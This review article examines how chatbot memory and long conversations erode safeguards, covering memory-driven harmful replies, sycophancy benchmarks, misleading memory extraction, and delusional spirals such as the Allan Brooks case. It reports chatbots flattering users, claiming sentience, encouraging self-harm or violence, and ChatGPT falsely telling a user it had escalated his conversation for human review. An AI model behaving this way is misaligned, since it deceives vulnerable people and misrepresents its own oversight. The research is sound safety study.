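Not all of these replies would be dangerous in practice. One request asks why the president is so stupid and another asks whether the user should sell sex, and a chatbot could answer either badly without putting anyone at serious risk.

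### Why the subject of a memory matters

Guo and colleagues then added harmless conversations with one recurring subject: irritability, depression, illness, money trouble or loneliness. They kept the harmful requests the same. GPT-4o's harmful replies increased mainly where the new conversations and the request shared a subject. Elsewhere they stayed level or fell. A history of money trouble can make a question about cheating on taxes seem understandable, but it does little to explain a request for insults.

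The extra conversations barely changed the overall rate, which rose from 28.6% to 29.2% with GPT-4o and LDAgent, but they did affect which requests the model handled badly. Searching memories by meaning makes this worse, because it retrieves those most closely related to the request, which are also the most likely to make it seem justified.

However, the number of memories given to the model matters. The main tests always used three. When the researchers varied the number for GPT-4o-mini with LDAgent, the harmful rate rose from 23.1% with no memories to 25.1% with one, 28.1% with three and 31.2% with ten. More memories make it more likely that one will fit, but they also make the whole prompt more personal. With MemOS, adding a description of the user's personality raised GPT-4o-mini's rate further, from 28.7% to 35.4%.

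The researchers also looked at the activations inside Qwen3-8B. Harmful requests without memories produced activations similar to those of other malicious requests, but adding memories moved the activations toward those of harmless requests. This shift is consistent with intent legitimation, but adding any harmless text might have a similar effect.

A reminder not to use memories as a justification reduced the number of harmful replies, which also supports the explanation. But with two memory systems, the reminder made GPT-4o-mini give harmful replies less often than it did without any memories, so the reminder must also have made the model more cautious in general.

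Some users seemed more likely to get harmful replies than others. A language model wrote 1,986 further requests to fit the fictional users' lives. With MemOS, Qwen3-235B gave harmful replies to 40.8% of the requests for Deborah, who had lost close relatives and friends and relied on the assistant emotionally. The rate was 15.9% for Evan, who mostly talked about his daily routine. But Deborah's requests also got harmful replies more often without memories (15.8%, against 6.6% for Evan's), so her reliance on the assistant can't explain the whole difference. The model that wrote these requests had instructions to hide a harmful purpose in them, which makes this part of the test closer to a deliberate attack.

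PS-Bench tests each request alone, so it can't show whether a model would recover or get worse later in the conversation. Its users are fictional, and newer models have replaced several of the models it tested. The memory systems are separate products that developers can add to a model, and the ones inside ChatGPT or Claude may behave differently.

### Agreement with a remembered person

Users rarely ask chatbots for help with crimes, but they often ask whether they were right. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at American colleges bring their usual queries to a chatbot for two weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and kept each student's exchanges in a single conversation. The students sent about 90 queries each on average.

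The researchers then gave five models ten stories about everyday conflicts over things like eating habits and travel. Each story ended with the user asking whether they had been in the wrong. The stories came from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the original writers were in the wrong. A reply counted as agreement if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The automatic judge matched the human reviewers' majority verdict 81.5% of the time.

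Each model answered with no context, with a participant's whole conversation, and with a memory profile that the researchers had distilled from that conversation.

| Model | Agreement with no context | Change with the whole conversation | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
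| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

A memory profile would therefore raise the share of Gemini's replies that agree with the user from 30% to about 75%. The profile was a summary of the conversation, so it contained no new information about the user. In three of the models, it still had a much larger effect than the conversation itself, and the amount of text can't explain the difference.

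The profile came with a prompt that told the model to personalise its answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts in the profile. Some of the effect had nothing to do with the user, since artificial conversations about unrelated topics also raised agreement, by 15 points in Llama and 9 points in Gemini.

GPT-5.1's result shows that a model can receive a profile of the user without becoming more agreeable, at least with this kind of profile. The researchers could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots, because the companies don't offer them through the programming interface. Two weeks is also short compared with the relationships described in the lawsuits.

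In a May 2025 post about the flattering GPT-4o update it had withdrawn, OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. The update had combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and users' ratings of replies. OpenAI thought these changes might have caused the problem together, although each had looked beneficial on its own, so we can't tell from this episode how much memory contributed.

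Turning memory off is a more direct way to test what remembering the user adds. *PersistBench* includes 200 cases that pair a list of memories with a question whose answer should not depend on the user's beliefs. A model failed a case if any one of three replies was sycophantic. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was about 98%, and even the best model, GPT-5.2, failed 59% of the cases. Ordinary users should expect far lower rates, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find combinations that made models fail, and one sycophantic reply in three was enough to count as a failure.

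Five of the models also answered the same questions without memories, and their average failure rate was about 30%. Even this may be an overestimate, because the judge still saw the memories and could have mistaken a coincidence for agreement.

In another check, the researchers replaced the memories in a sample of cases with memories from other cases. Sycophancy failure rates, which had ranged from 59% to 100% across the models, fell to between 6% and 42%. As in PS-Bench, the memories usually had to fit the question to cause many failures. But the researchers had chosen the original combinations because they produced failures, so almost any change would have lowered the rate. The true effect is probably smaller than these drops.

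### What extraction leaves out

A memory can also be more misleading than the conversation it came from. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science, medicine or morality. They asked models a related question, supplying either the whole conversation or the memories that Mem0, MemOS or Zep extracted from it. They counted how often a model answered correctly without this context but gave the wrong answer suggested by the misconception with it.

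On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the whole conversation, compared with 18.1% with Zep's memories, 34.3% with MemOS's and 41.2% with Mem0's. Mem0's rate was about seven times the whole-conversation rate, even though it supplied an average of only 1.3 memories, or 47 tokens, per moral question. The effects were much smaller in science and medicine, where the rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

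This is probably because extraction often keeps what the user claimed and drops the chatbot's correction. To test this, the researchers varied how the chatbot responded to the misconception. On moral questions, Mem0's rate was 43.7% when the chatbot had supported the user and 42.1% when it had argued back, so the objections made almost no difference. Zep's rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, which suggests that it kept some of the objections. When the user accepted the correction, Mem0 recorded the user's change of mind but not the chatbot's argument, and its rate dropped to 6.9%.

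This could matter a great deal for someone at risk. Suppose a user says they no longer need their medication, and the chatbot urges them to talk to their doctor first. If the system stores only "The user no longer needs medication", the next chat starts from that belief, with no record of the warning.

Accurate memories had an equally strong effect in the other direction. When the user had been right, memories corrected 72% to 87% of the moral answers that models had got wrong without context, and 38% to 43% of the scientific ones. The models tended to follow a memory whether it was true or false.

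### When agreement becomes a safety failure

Much of this agreement endangers nobody. If a chatbot remembers that a tired user avoids coffee, it should suggest something else. If it tells a student they were right in an argument about travel plans, when most people would disagree, it is flattering them and giving poor advice, but safeguards don't exist to prevent that kind of harm. Agreement becomes a safety failure when it replaces a needed refusal, warning or crisis response.

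A useful test is whether the remembered fact changes the danger. An allergy does, so the chatbot should change its advice. The warning should stay if the user believes allergies are imaginary, however often they have said so, because the belief doesn't change the danger. The user's love of camping doesn't affect what someone could do with the altered kiln.

A user's job is a harder case. A nurse has good reasons to ask about dangerous doses, and a chatbot that remembers the job can give a more useful answer. But the memory may be out of date, the user may have made up the job, or the nurse may be the one in danger. In *PersistBench*, deferring to a user's claimed expertise was a common failure.

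It is even less clear whether political agreement counts as a weakened safeguard. Jain and colleagues found that a model's explanations of policy moved closer to users' views only when it could infer those views. They argue that some mirroring is welcome in personal advice but inappropriate in political discussion. Hearing only one's own opinions may do harm over time, but it doesn't remove a protection from someone in danger.

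No experiment has yet tested serious requests using the histories of real people. Jain and colleagues used real histories but asked about minor conflicts, and PS-Bench tested serious requests with invented users. We therefore can't infer from a 45-point rise in agreement about everyday arguments how the same model would respond to a user it remembered who wanted to stop taking insulin.

### Risk that builds up from ordinary use

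Memory keeps growing, so a product that is safe in its first week may be less safe after a year. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. In one example, an assistant in a medical practice stores notes about one patient's diabetes. Months later, another patient with diabetes asks about medication, and the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply. Nobody attacked the system, and each step seemed reasonable at the time.

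Counting failures over time would be a misleading measure of memory's effect. The researchers ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, in the period before its collapse. Unsafe replies accumulated even without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. Similarly, a chatbot's failures could increase because a user's messages become more desperate, not because the chatbot remembers the user.

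To separate the two effects, they saved copies of the memory after different numbers of interactions and gave every copy the same test requests. The agent could read the memory but not add to it, so one test could not affect the next. They also ran each request with no memory. Their measure was

q(ℓ) = the share of test requests for which memory caused a violation after ℓ interactions

A violation counted only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without memory was safe, and the researchers could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved.

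This rate tended to rise as memory accumulated, both in office assistants with eight kinds of memory and in agents that keep notes in files on a computer. Changing the order of the interactions made little difference, so the contents of the memory seemed to matter more. Unlike D(h), q can't fall below zero, because it ignores requests that memory made safer. It can therefore show that one kind of harm grows, but not whether memory makes an agent less safe overall. Many of the tests used requests that had caused trouble in a pilot, though a random sample showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

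Most of these failures involved confidential, outdated or wrongly combined information. In one, a summary merged two employees' severance payments into a range of £15,000 to £25,000, and the agent then promised a third employee £20,000. These cases differ considerably from a chatbot comforting a lonely user, but one of the proposed mechanisms could apply to both. The file-keeping agents had read so many routine notes about passwords and settings that exposing a password may have seemed normal.

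*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how memories can make risky conduct look normal. In one example, a user reports that coffee relieves headaches, and the agent stores this as a success. After several similar reports, the agent recommends large amounts of coffee as a treatment. The benchmark gave models both accurate and misleading memories, then asked three rounds of related questions, storing each answer for the next round. In some tests, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious advice.

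The biased feedback made the answers worse. By the third round, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave risky answers to 89% of the questions with the feedback and 81% without it. For Llama 3.3 70B the figures were 90% and 81%, and for GPT-4o they were 94.0% and 91.7%. Without the feedback, the rates changed little from the first round to the third, so storing the models' own bad answers was not enough to make later answers steadily worse.

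The starting rates were already very high, at 88.9% for GPT-4o, because Xie and colleagues had planted misleading memories and used persuasion techniques to refine the questions. The benchmark is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, but the comparison between feedback and no feedback is more informative. Real users also tend to reward answers they like, and a memory system can carry the effect of that reward into the next conversation without further training.

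### Known risks that change the tone but not the caution

Memory should also make a chatbot safer, because it can reveal that ordinary advice would be dangerous for a particular person. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) looked for this benefit in chat histories donated by 1,252 ChatGPT users recruited in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health.

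For 5,657 of these conversations, the user had revealed lasting facts relevant to their health in earlier chats. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7, first without those facts and then with a profile containing them. A score of 3 or below counted as high risk. Adding the profile raised the share of high-risk conversations from 29.3% to 44.9%. About 18% of conversations moved into the high-risk group, and fewer than 3% moved out.

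In one case, ChatGPT recommended heavy exercises to a user who wanted to tone their muscles. The advice scored 6 for a general user but 1 for this one, who had had surgery on the small intestine and risked a serious hernia. Fitness advice had the largest increase in risk in all four countries, although it looked fairly safe without the profiles.

The 15.6-point rise is a large-scale example of missed accumulation rather than safeguard degradation. The replies were identical in both rounds of scoring, but the profiles showed that users needed more care than the replies provided.

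In the high-risk conversations the researchers read, the user had usually already disclosed the important fact, in the same chat or an earlier one. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT used what users had disclosed to adapt its tone and content, but did not add warnings or refer them to a professional. A reply could be warmer and more personal because the user was ill, and still recommend something that the illness made unsafe.

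The profiles contain information that could have been available to ChatGPT, but its memory may not have held all of it. The conversations go back to December 2022, and the researchers could not see which facts the product had supplied to the model. ChatGPT may have failed to use a warning in some cases and never received one in others. OpenAI's temporary safety notes address part of this gap, but they cover signs of acute danger, not old operations.

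The scoring method may also exaggerate the rise. The second set of instructions allowed the judge to take off a point if the user was especially vulnerable. A one-point deduction can't explain the largest changes, since about one conversation in seven or eight lost at least three points. The users were crowdworkers who had agreed to share their chats for money, so the figures do not represent whole countries.

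Even without the profiles, the share of high-risk conversations rose with newer models, from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1, in all four countries, although people may also have asked different questions over time.

More selective retrieval would not necessarily help these users. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that let through only memories similar enough to the user's question. At the strictest setting, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but the models failed to use helpful memories in 97% of cases, up from 20%. A note about intestinal surgery isn't very similar to a question about toning muscles, so a strict filter could easily leave it out even though it should change the answer.

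## How do user and chatbot change what each treats as normal?

Co-drift is a gradual change in what both user and chatbot treat as normal as they adapt to each other. One person whose chats researchers studied began by asking for career advice and later started planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Tests that use replayed transcripts or stored memories examine only one side of a relationship.

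### The theory of mutual reinforcement

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains this kind of change as a feedback loop. *Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. Two of the researchers treat patients in British mental health clinics and report similar dynamics in people with emerging psychosis and mania.

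The user brings ordinary habits of thought to the loop. People give extra weight to information that fits their beliefs, reason toward comforting conclusions and prefer the company of people who agree with them. They also attribute feelings and intentions to things that talk. Mental illness can strengthen these habits, though they aren't signs of it. People with psychosis tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence, and people with social anxiety may prefer a companion that can't reject them.

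The chatbot helps change what both sides treat as normal, partly because it is sycophantic. People rate its replies during training and tend to like agreement, so it learns to agree with users. It also adapts its manner to the conversation, and it writes fluently and confidently whether or not it is right.

The loop could then work like this:

1. A user mentions a tentative suspicion, such as that colleagues left them out of lunch on purpose.
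2. The chatbot treats the suspicion as plausible.
3. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable and sympathetic outsider, and states the suspicion more firmly.
4. The firmer statement enters the context window, and the next reply adapts to it.

Dohnány and colleagues call the result a "single-person echo chamber". The chatbot repeats the user's own interpretation in a stronger form, and the user mistakes it for a second opinion.

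To show that such a loop is possible, the researchers had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play users with different degrees of paranoia and another play the chatbot. Across 300 conversations of ten turns each, each side's paranoia predicted the other's in the next message. The effect was somewhat larger from user to chatbot (a coefficient of 0.45) than from chatbot to user (0.37). No human took part, so the simulation shows only that two language models can form the loop. The researchers had also told the chatbot to respond in one of six styles, some of which reinforced paranoia. They describe many aspects of their theory as speculative, including how common the loop is.

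### A toy model of the loop

A toy model makes the theory easier to examine. Its numbers are invented and don't describe any real conversation. Imagine a line on which 0 is the chatbot's trained norm and 1 is a user's unusual belief. Let u be the user's position and c the chatbot's. In each turn, each side moves 10% of the way toward the other:

u(next) = u + 0.1 × (c − u)

c(next) = c + 0.1 × (u − c)

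The user starts at 1, their original belief, and the chatbot starts at 0, its trained norm. After one turn they are at 0.9 and 0.1, after five turns at about 0.66 and 0.34, and eventually both settle at 0.5. The user's move toward moderation looks like progress, but the chatbot has moved halfway to the user's original belief, and neither has a reason to object because they now agree.

A constant pull back to the norm prevents this. Suppose that the chatbot also loses 10% of its distance from 0 in each turn:

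c(next) = c + 0.1 × (u − c) − 0.1 × c

The chatbot still drifts at first, to about 0.29 after eight turns, but then both sides return toward 0. After 50 turns, the user is at about 0.10 and the chatbot at 0.06.

This recovery depends on a user who can be persuaded, but psychiatrists define delusions partly by their resistance to contrary evidence. If the user stays at 1 whatever the chatbot writes, the chatbot ends up at 0.5 with the same pull and at 1 without it.

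Averaging can't explain every spiral, because an average of two positions always lies between them. In the first version of the model, neither side can get past 1. Yet people in delusional spirals can end up with beliefs far more extreme than anything either side began with, so at least one side must be adding new material. Suppose the chatbot adds 0.01 per turn by making the idea sound slightly more important than the user did. With no pull back to the norm, both sides pass 1 after a little over 100 turns and keep going, but with the 10% pull, both level off at 0.1.

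A chatbot's agreement can make a user more confident in an idea if the user counts it as evidence. Suppose someone gives an idea a 1% chance of being true and thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if it is true. If the user treats each reply as independent, ten agreements multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the probability to about 91%. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the idea was true, the ten replies gave no information about it.

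The Decoder describes a simulation of this problem in which the chatbot, when flattering, chose the reply that best confirmed the simulated user's opinion, whether or not it was true. The simulation covered 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of flattery. Users spiralled into false beliefs significantly more often with a chatbot that flattered only 10% of the time than with an impartial one. When the chatbot always flattered, half of the users became more than 99% confident in something false while others quickly learned the truth, a split that an average over all users would hide.

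### What 19 people's chats contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* draws on 391,562 messages from 4,761 real conversations. The logs came from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, or from their families. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

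The researchers defined 28 behaviours and had the model Gemini 3 Flash decide which of them appeared in each message. People checked a sample of 560 decisions and rejected nearly two in five of those that found a behaviour present, so the percentages are approximate and may be too high.

The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, but this category is broad. It includes attributing grand significance to the user or their ideas (37.5% of chatbot messages) and summarising what the user had just said (36.3%), which a good therapist also does. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages.

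All 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot or strong friendship with it. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience. When a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely to claim sentience soon afterwards. This is consistent with what the theory predicts about how the chatbot responds to the user.

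The researchers also estimated how long a conversation would continue after each kind of message, adjusting for how far into the conversation the message came. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Claims of sentience also predicted longer conversations. These messages may not have caused people to keep talking, because a user who was already attached might both invite a declaration of love and stay longer.

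Two researchers checked every user message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 suicidal messages and 82 violent ones. After the suicidal messages, the chatbots acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9% of cases they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. Their replies to violent thoughts were worse. They discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%. (One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, apparently confusing the two figures.)

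In one of the violent cases, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and take revenge afterwards if he still wanted to. This might have delayed an attack, but by that point in the conversation the chatbot had accepted that the company had killed someone and was treating the murder of strangers as a reasonable response that could wait.

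These percentages describe a small and unusual group. Many of the 19 came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, and journalists referred others. The researchers left out transcripts that showed no sign of delusion, so we can't use the study to estimate how often such conversations happen. The study also has no comparison group. If GPT-4o flattered everyone in 70% of its messages, flattery alone wouldn't explain why these people lost touch with reality and most users didn't.

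### Who influences whom?

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed a nearly identical collection of messages to find out which side drives the delusion. An automated classifier labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then tried to predict each label from the earlier ones. For a user's message, the equation has this form:

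log-odds of endorsing a delusion = a + b × C + d × U

Log-odds express a probability in a form that lets influences be added together. C is the remaining influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages, and U is the remaining influence of the user's. Both rise with new delusional messages and then fade. The numbers b and d measure the strength of each influence, and a is the starting level. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

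| Influence | Strength | Turns until half of it fades | Average contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message strongly affected the next reply, but the effect was brief. By these estimates, less than 0.1% of it remained after five turns, compared with about a quarter of the chatbot's influence on itself. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after someone has stopped pushing it. The result fits the experiments in which models tended to repeat their own previous behaviour, whether refusing or complying. It also suggests testing whether a chatbot can recover after giving a bad reply, which developers often don't do.

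The chatbot also seemed to influence the user. When the researchers removed that influence from their equations, the predictions worsened by far more than chance could explain. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs, which suggests that the chatbots supplied much of the delusional content. However, chatbot messages are usually longer, which leaves more room for a delusion.

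The chatbot's messages could improve predictions of a user's next delusional message without influencing the user. For example, if a user hints at a strange belief and the chatbot restates it plainly, the classifier may miss the hint but catch the restatement. The restatement would then predict the user's next delusional message simply because it revealed what the user already thought. The classifier did miss about a fifth of the user messages that people considered delusional, and about a third of those it flagged were false alarms. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured causes could also explain the pattern. An experiment could settle the matter, but they point out that it would be unethical to provoke delusions on purpose.

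### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no known history of mental illness, that he had discovered a mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on it. The conversation began with an ordinary question about mathematics. It took up 300 hours over about three weeks, Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. According to the New York Times, Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

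Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the transcript with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that ChatGPT did much more than agree with Brooks. It told him that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and urged him to report them to the US National Security Agency. It encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and it treated signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die. In the toy model, a conversation can leave its starting range only if one side keeps adding new material, as ChatGPT did here.

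Brooks broke out of the belief with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Gemini later did badly when researchers gave it Lee's long delusional dialogue, so it may have helped Brooks that Gemini hadn't spent three weeks building the theory with him. According to Longreads, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, similarly said that chatbots can have trouble recognising that a long conversation has become absurd and correcting course.

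When Brooks told ChatGPT that someone should report the conversation to OpenAI, it said it was going to "escalate this conversation internally". He asked whether this was true, and ChatGPT insisted that it was. It said that his distress had automatically triggered one warning and that it had manually triggered another. A few hours later, it told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident. It had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review and can't see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation.

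The false promise was especially harmful because it gave Brooks a reason to stop looking for real help. He wrote to OpenAI's support team anyway. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. After he objected, the next reply gave general advice about chatbot mistakes.

Adler also ran some of OpenAI's safety classifiers on the chats. According to Futurism, the company had developed them with MIT and released them publicly. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had tools capable of detecting the problem but that they were disconnected from the rest of its safety system. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, however, says it is unclear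 whether OpenAI was using the classifiers on conversations at the time.

The classifier results show that an automated system could have noticed a pattern that is hard to see in any single message, but not how many false alarms it would have raised. If the classifiers also mark half of all ordinary chats as too agreeable, a high score is weak evidence of danger, and OpenAI would need to look for scores that stay high or keep rising.

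Brooks's case doesn't demonstrate safeguard degradation either, because nobody has compared ChatGPT's late replies with its replies to the same messages in a new chat. GPT-4o was highly sycophantic in spring 2025, so it might have flattered his theory from the start.

### Delusional language in simulated conversations

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, tried to measure how people's language changes as they talk to a chatbot. They couldn't observe the same person with and without a history of delusional language, so they built simulated users from old Reddit posts. One group of 1,166 simulated users was based on people who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. The comparison group was based on people who posted about topics such as cooking and engineering and never in the mental health forums.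 The researchers matched the two groups on general writing style, topics and activity.

GPT-5-nano simulated each user by imitating five of that person's posts. It talked for 34 turns with GPT-5 or with one of two small open models, from the Llama and Qwen families. A classifier then scored every message from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembled posts from the mental health forums. The full set contains 3,500 conversations.

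With GPT-5, the score rose by an average of 0.021 per turn for the first group and fell by 0.013 per turn for the comparison group. The other two models produced similar results. The first group's rise with GPT-5 can't have been steady, because a straight line with that slope and the group's average of 0.75 would end above 1. Language that questioned whether reality was genuine increased most. The chatbots often responded by saying, for example, that it can be hard to prove what is real. This is a defensible philosophical position, but it doesn't help someone who is losing touch with reality.

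The difference between the groups doesn't show that the chatbots caused the rise. A language model that imitates a frightened person may become more extreme by itself, because it copies its own earlier messages as well as the posts. The researchers acknowledge this possibility.

In a more informative second experiment, the researchers gave each chatbot the user's current score before every reply. The chatbots became more careful, and the first group's scores now fell, by 0.019 per turn with GPT-5. The simulated users came from the same group of people, so the change in the chatbots' replies must have altered what these users wrote. It is unknown whether real people would respond the same way.

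The score is also a rough measure of delusion. Several of the forums were for people with depersonalisation, who feel unreal or detached but often know that the feeling is false. The classifier was trained to distinguish those forums from ones about cooking and physics, so a high score may partly reflect the topic rather than delusion. Shimgekar and colleagues make no clinical claims based on the score.

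### Judging the whole course of a conversation

Most safety tests check whether a single reply is acceptable. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, most of whom work in psychiatry, argue that single replies are the wrong thing to assess for mental health, because harm can build up without any reply that a reviewer would mark as unsafe. A user might lose sleep, use the chatbot compulsively, withdraw from other people and think about little else. The researchers compare testing only the end point to an alcohol programme that helps only people who already have jaundice.

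One proposal is to evaluate the whole dialogue. A test should record when the first worrying sign appears, whether the chatbot challenges it, and whether safety advice continues or stops after one mention. A test that checks only the ending would give the same mark to a chatbot that questioned a false belief from the third message and one that spent 40 messages developing it, if both ended by giving a helpline number.

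Current tests often run for about five turns, while harmful spirals can last for hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. Morrin and colleagues want to keep short tests, which are cheaper and easier to repeat, but they also want researchers to compare them with much longer conversations to find out whether a bad sign in the first five turns predicts what happens later.

They also warn that a transcript can't show a person's mental state. A calm person and a highly agitated one can write nearly the same words, and the patients at greatest risk are sometimes those who say least. So researchers would have to ask people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how much they want to continue, and then find out how they slept.

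Such measurements would also test whether refusals harm users, including abrupt endings that look safe in a transcript. Studies of psychotherapy link early or imposed endings to worse outcomes, and evidence from crisis lines suggests that a sudden disconnection can interrupt someone's recovery. These findings don't prove that a chatbot's refusal does harm, but developers can't detect such harm if they count every refusal as a success.

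An earlier review by Morrin and other colleagues, which Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) summarises, covered 17 cases from news reports. In some of them, people moved from practical use of a chatbot to a consuming fixation. Examining a whole conversation can reveal such a change, but not its cause.

### Was the user already becoming ill?

Someone who is becoming manic may sleep less, write more and have grander ideas whatever the chatbot says. The illness alone could therefore produce the longer sessions and increasingly delusional messages that the theory of mutual reinforcement predicts. Wong's *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* mentions a lawsuit involving a manic user who sent 1,460 messages in 48 hours, an average of about one every two minutes, day and night. Use on that scale may well be a symptom of mania, although two nights without sleep could also make mania worse.

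*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) notes that many people in reported cases already had mental health conditions. Delusions also incorporated earlier technologies, such as radio and television, that did not necessarily cause them. A person who would once have heard secret messages in a broadcast may now find them in a chatbot's replies.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) also objects to the comparison with *folie à deux*. In the classic cases, a person with a psychotic illness passed a delusion to someone close to them who didn't have such an illness. A chatbot isn't psychotic, so it can't literally play the first role. More importantly, we don't know what diagnosis most people in the reported chatbot cases would receive.

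The toy model shows why the two explanations are hard to tell apart. If the user, not the chatbot, adds 0.01 per turn because of a growing illness, and there is no pull back to the norm, both sides again pass 1 and keep going. The only difference is that the user now stays slightly ahead of the chatbot instead of slightly behind. Mehta and colleagues looked for this sort of difference in timing and found influence in both directions. Imperfect labels could easily blur such a small gap.

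Even if illness starts a spiral, the chatbot's behaviour can affect how far it goes. In the model, with the 10% pull back to the norm, the same ill user levels off at 0.2 instead of continuing without limit. But the model assumes the user keeps moving toward the chatbot's position, and in practice directly contradicting a delusion often fails.

Alex Taylor had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder before he came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT. Nolan reports that ChatGPT at first appeared to encourage his delusions and anger, and only later urged him to seek help. Police shot and killed him the same day, after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. His earlier diagnoses make it unlikely that ChatGPT created his illness, but they don't excuse its replies, because crisis responses are meant for people who are already in danger.

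Michael Lines, who sued OpenAI in July 2026, told ChatGPT he was worried he was delusional. According to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026), the logs show that it kept insisting he was Jesus anyway. Whatever caused his state, he had doubts of his own that the chatbot could have supported.

Brooks's case is the hardest of these to explain by illness alone, because he had no known psychiatric history and recovered his judgement with help from another chatbot. But someone with no earlier diagnosis can have a first episode, and one person's recovery doesn't show what would have happened without ChatGPT. The evidence that chatbots can reinforce an existing delusion is much stronger than the evidence that they create new ones in healthy people.

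### Secrecy, dependence and risk

Co-drift could also change behaviour without producing a false belief. A user might start hiding conversations, relying on the chatbot for every decision or taking risks that once seemed foolish. Researchers have studied these changes much less than delusions.

Dependence has the most evidence. Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies from OpenAI and MIT in which heavy chatbot use was associated with greater loneliness, isolation and emotional dependence, mainly among the most isolated participants. As with delusions, the direction of causation is unclear. Lonely people may use chatbots more, chatbots may make people lonelier, or both.

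For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through one. Some had dismissed the concerns of family and others around them, and one said they were too productive with chatbots to give them up. Some of these attitudes could outlast the delusion. But the study is small, and all nine participants reported a spiral, so it can't show how often dependence develops without one.

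The evidence on risk-taking comes more from OpenAI's admissions about its model than from measurements of its users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI as saying that a GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025 had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and "urging impulsive actions". The fault was in one version of the model and could affect someone's first conversation as well as their hundredth.

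A few individual accounts describe what users did. *Spiraling with ChatGPT* (Ha, 2025) reports on Eugene Torres, an accountant who had asked ChatGPT about the idea that reality is a simulation. ChatGPT reportedly encouraged him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine, and cut off his family and friends, and he did. His risk-taking and isolation were part of a delusional spiral, so his case can't show whether they would have happened without it.

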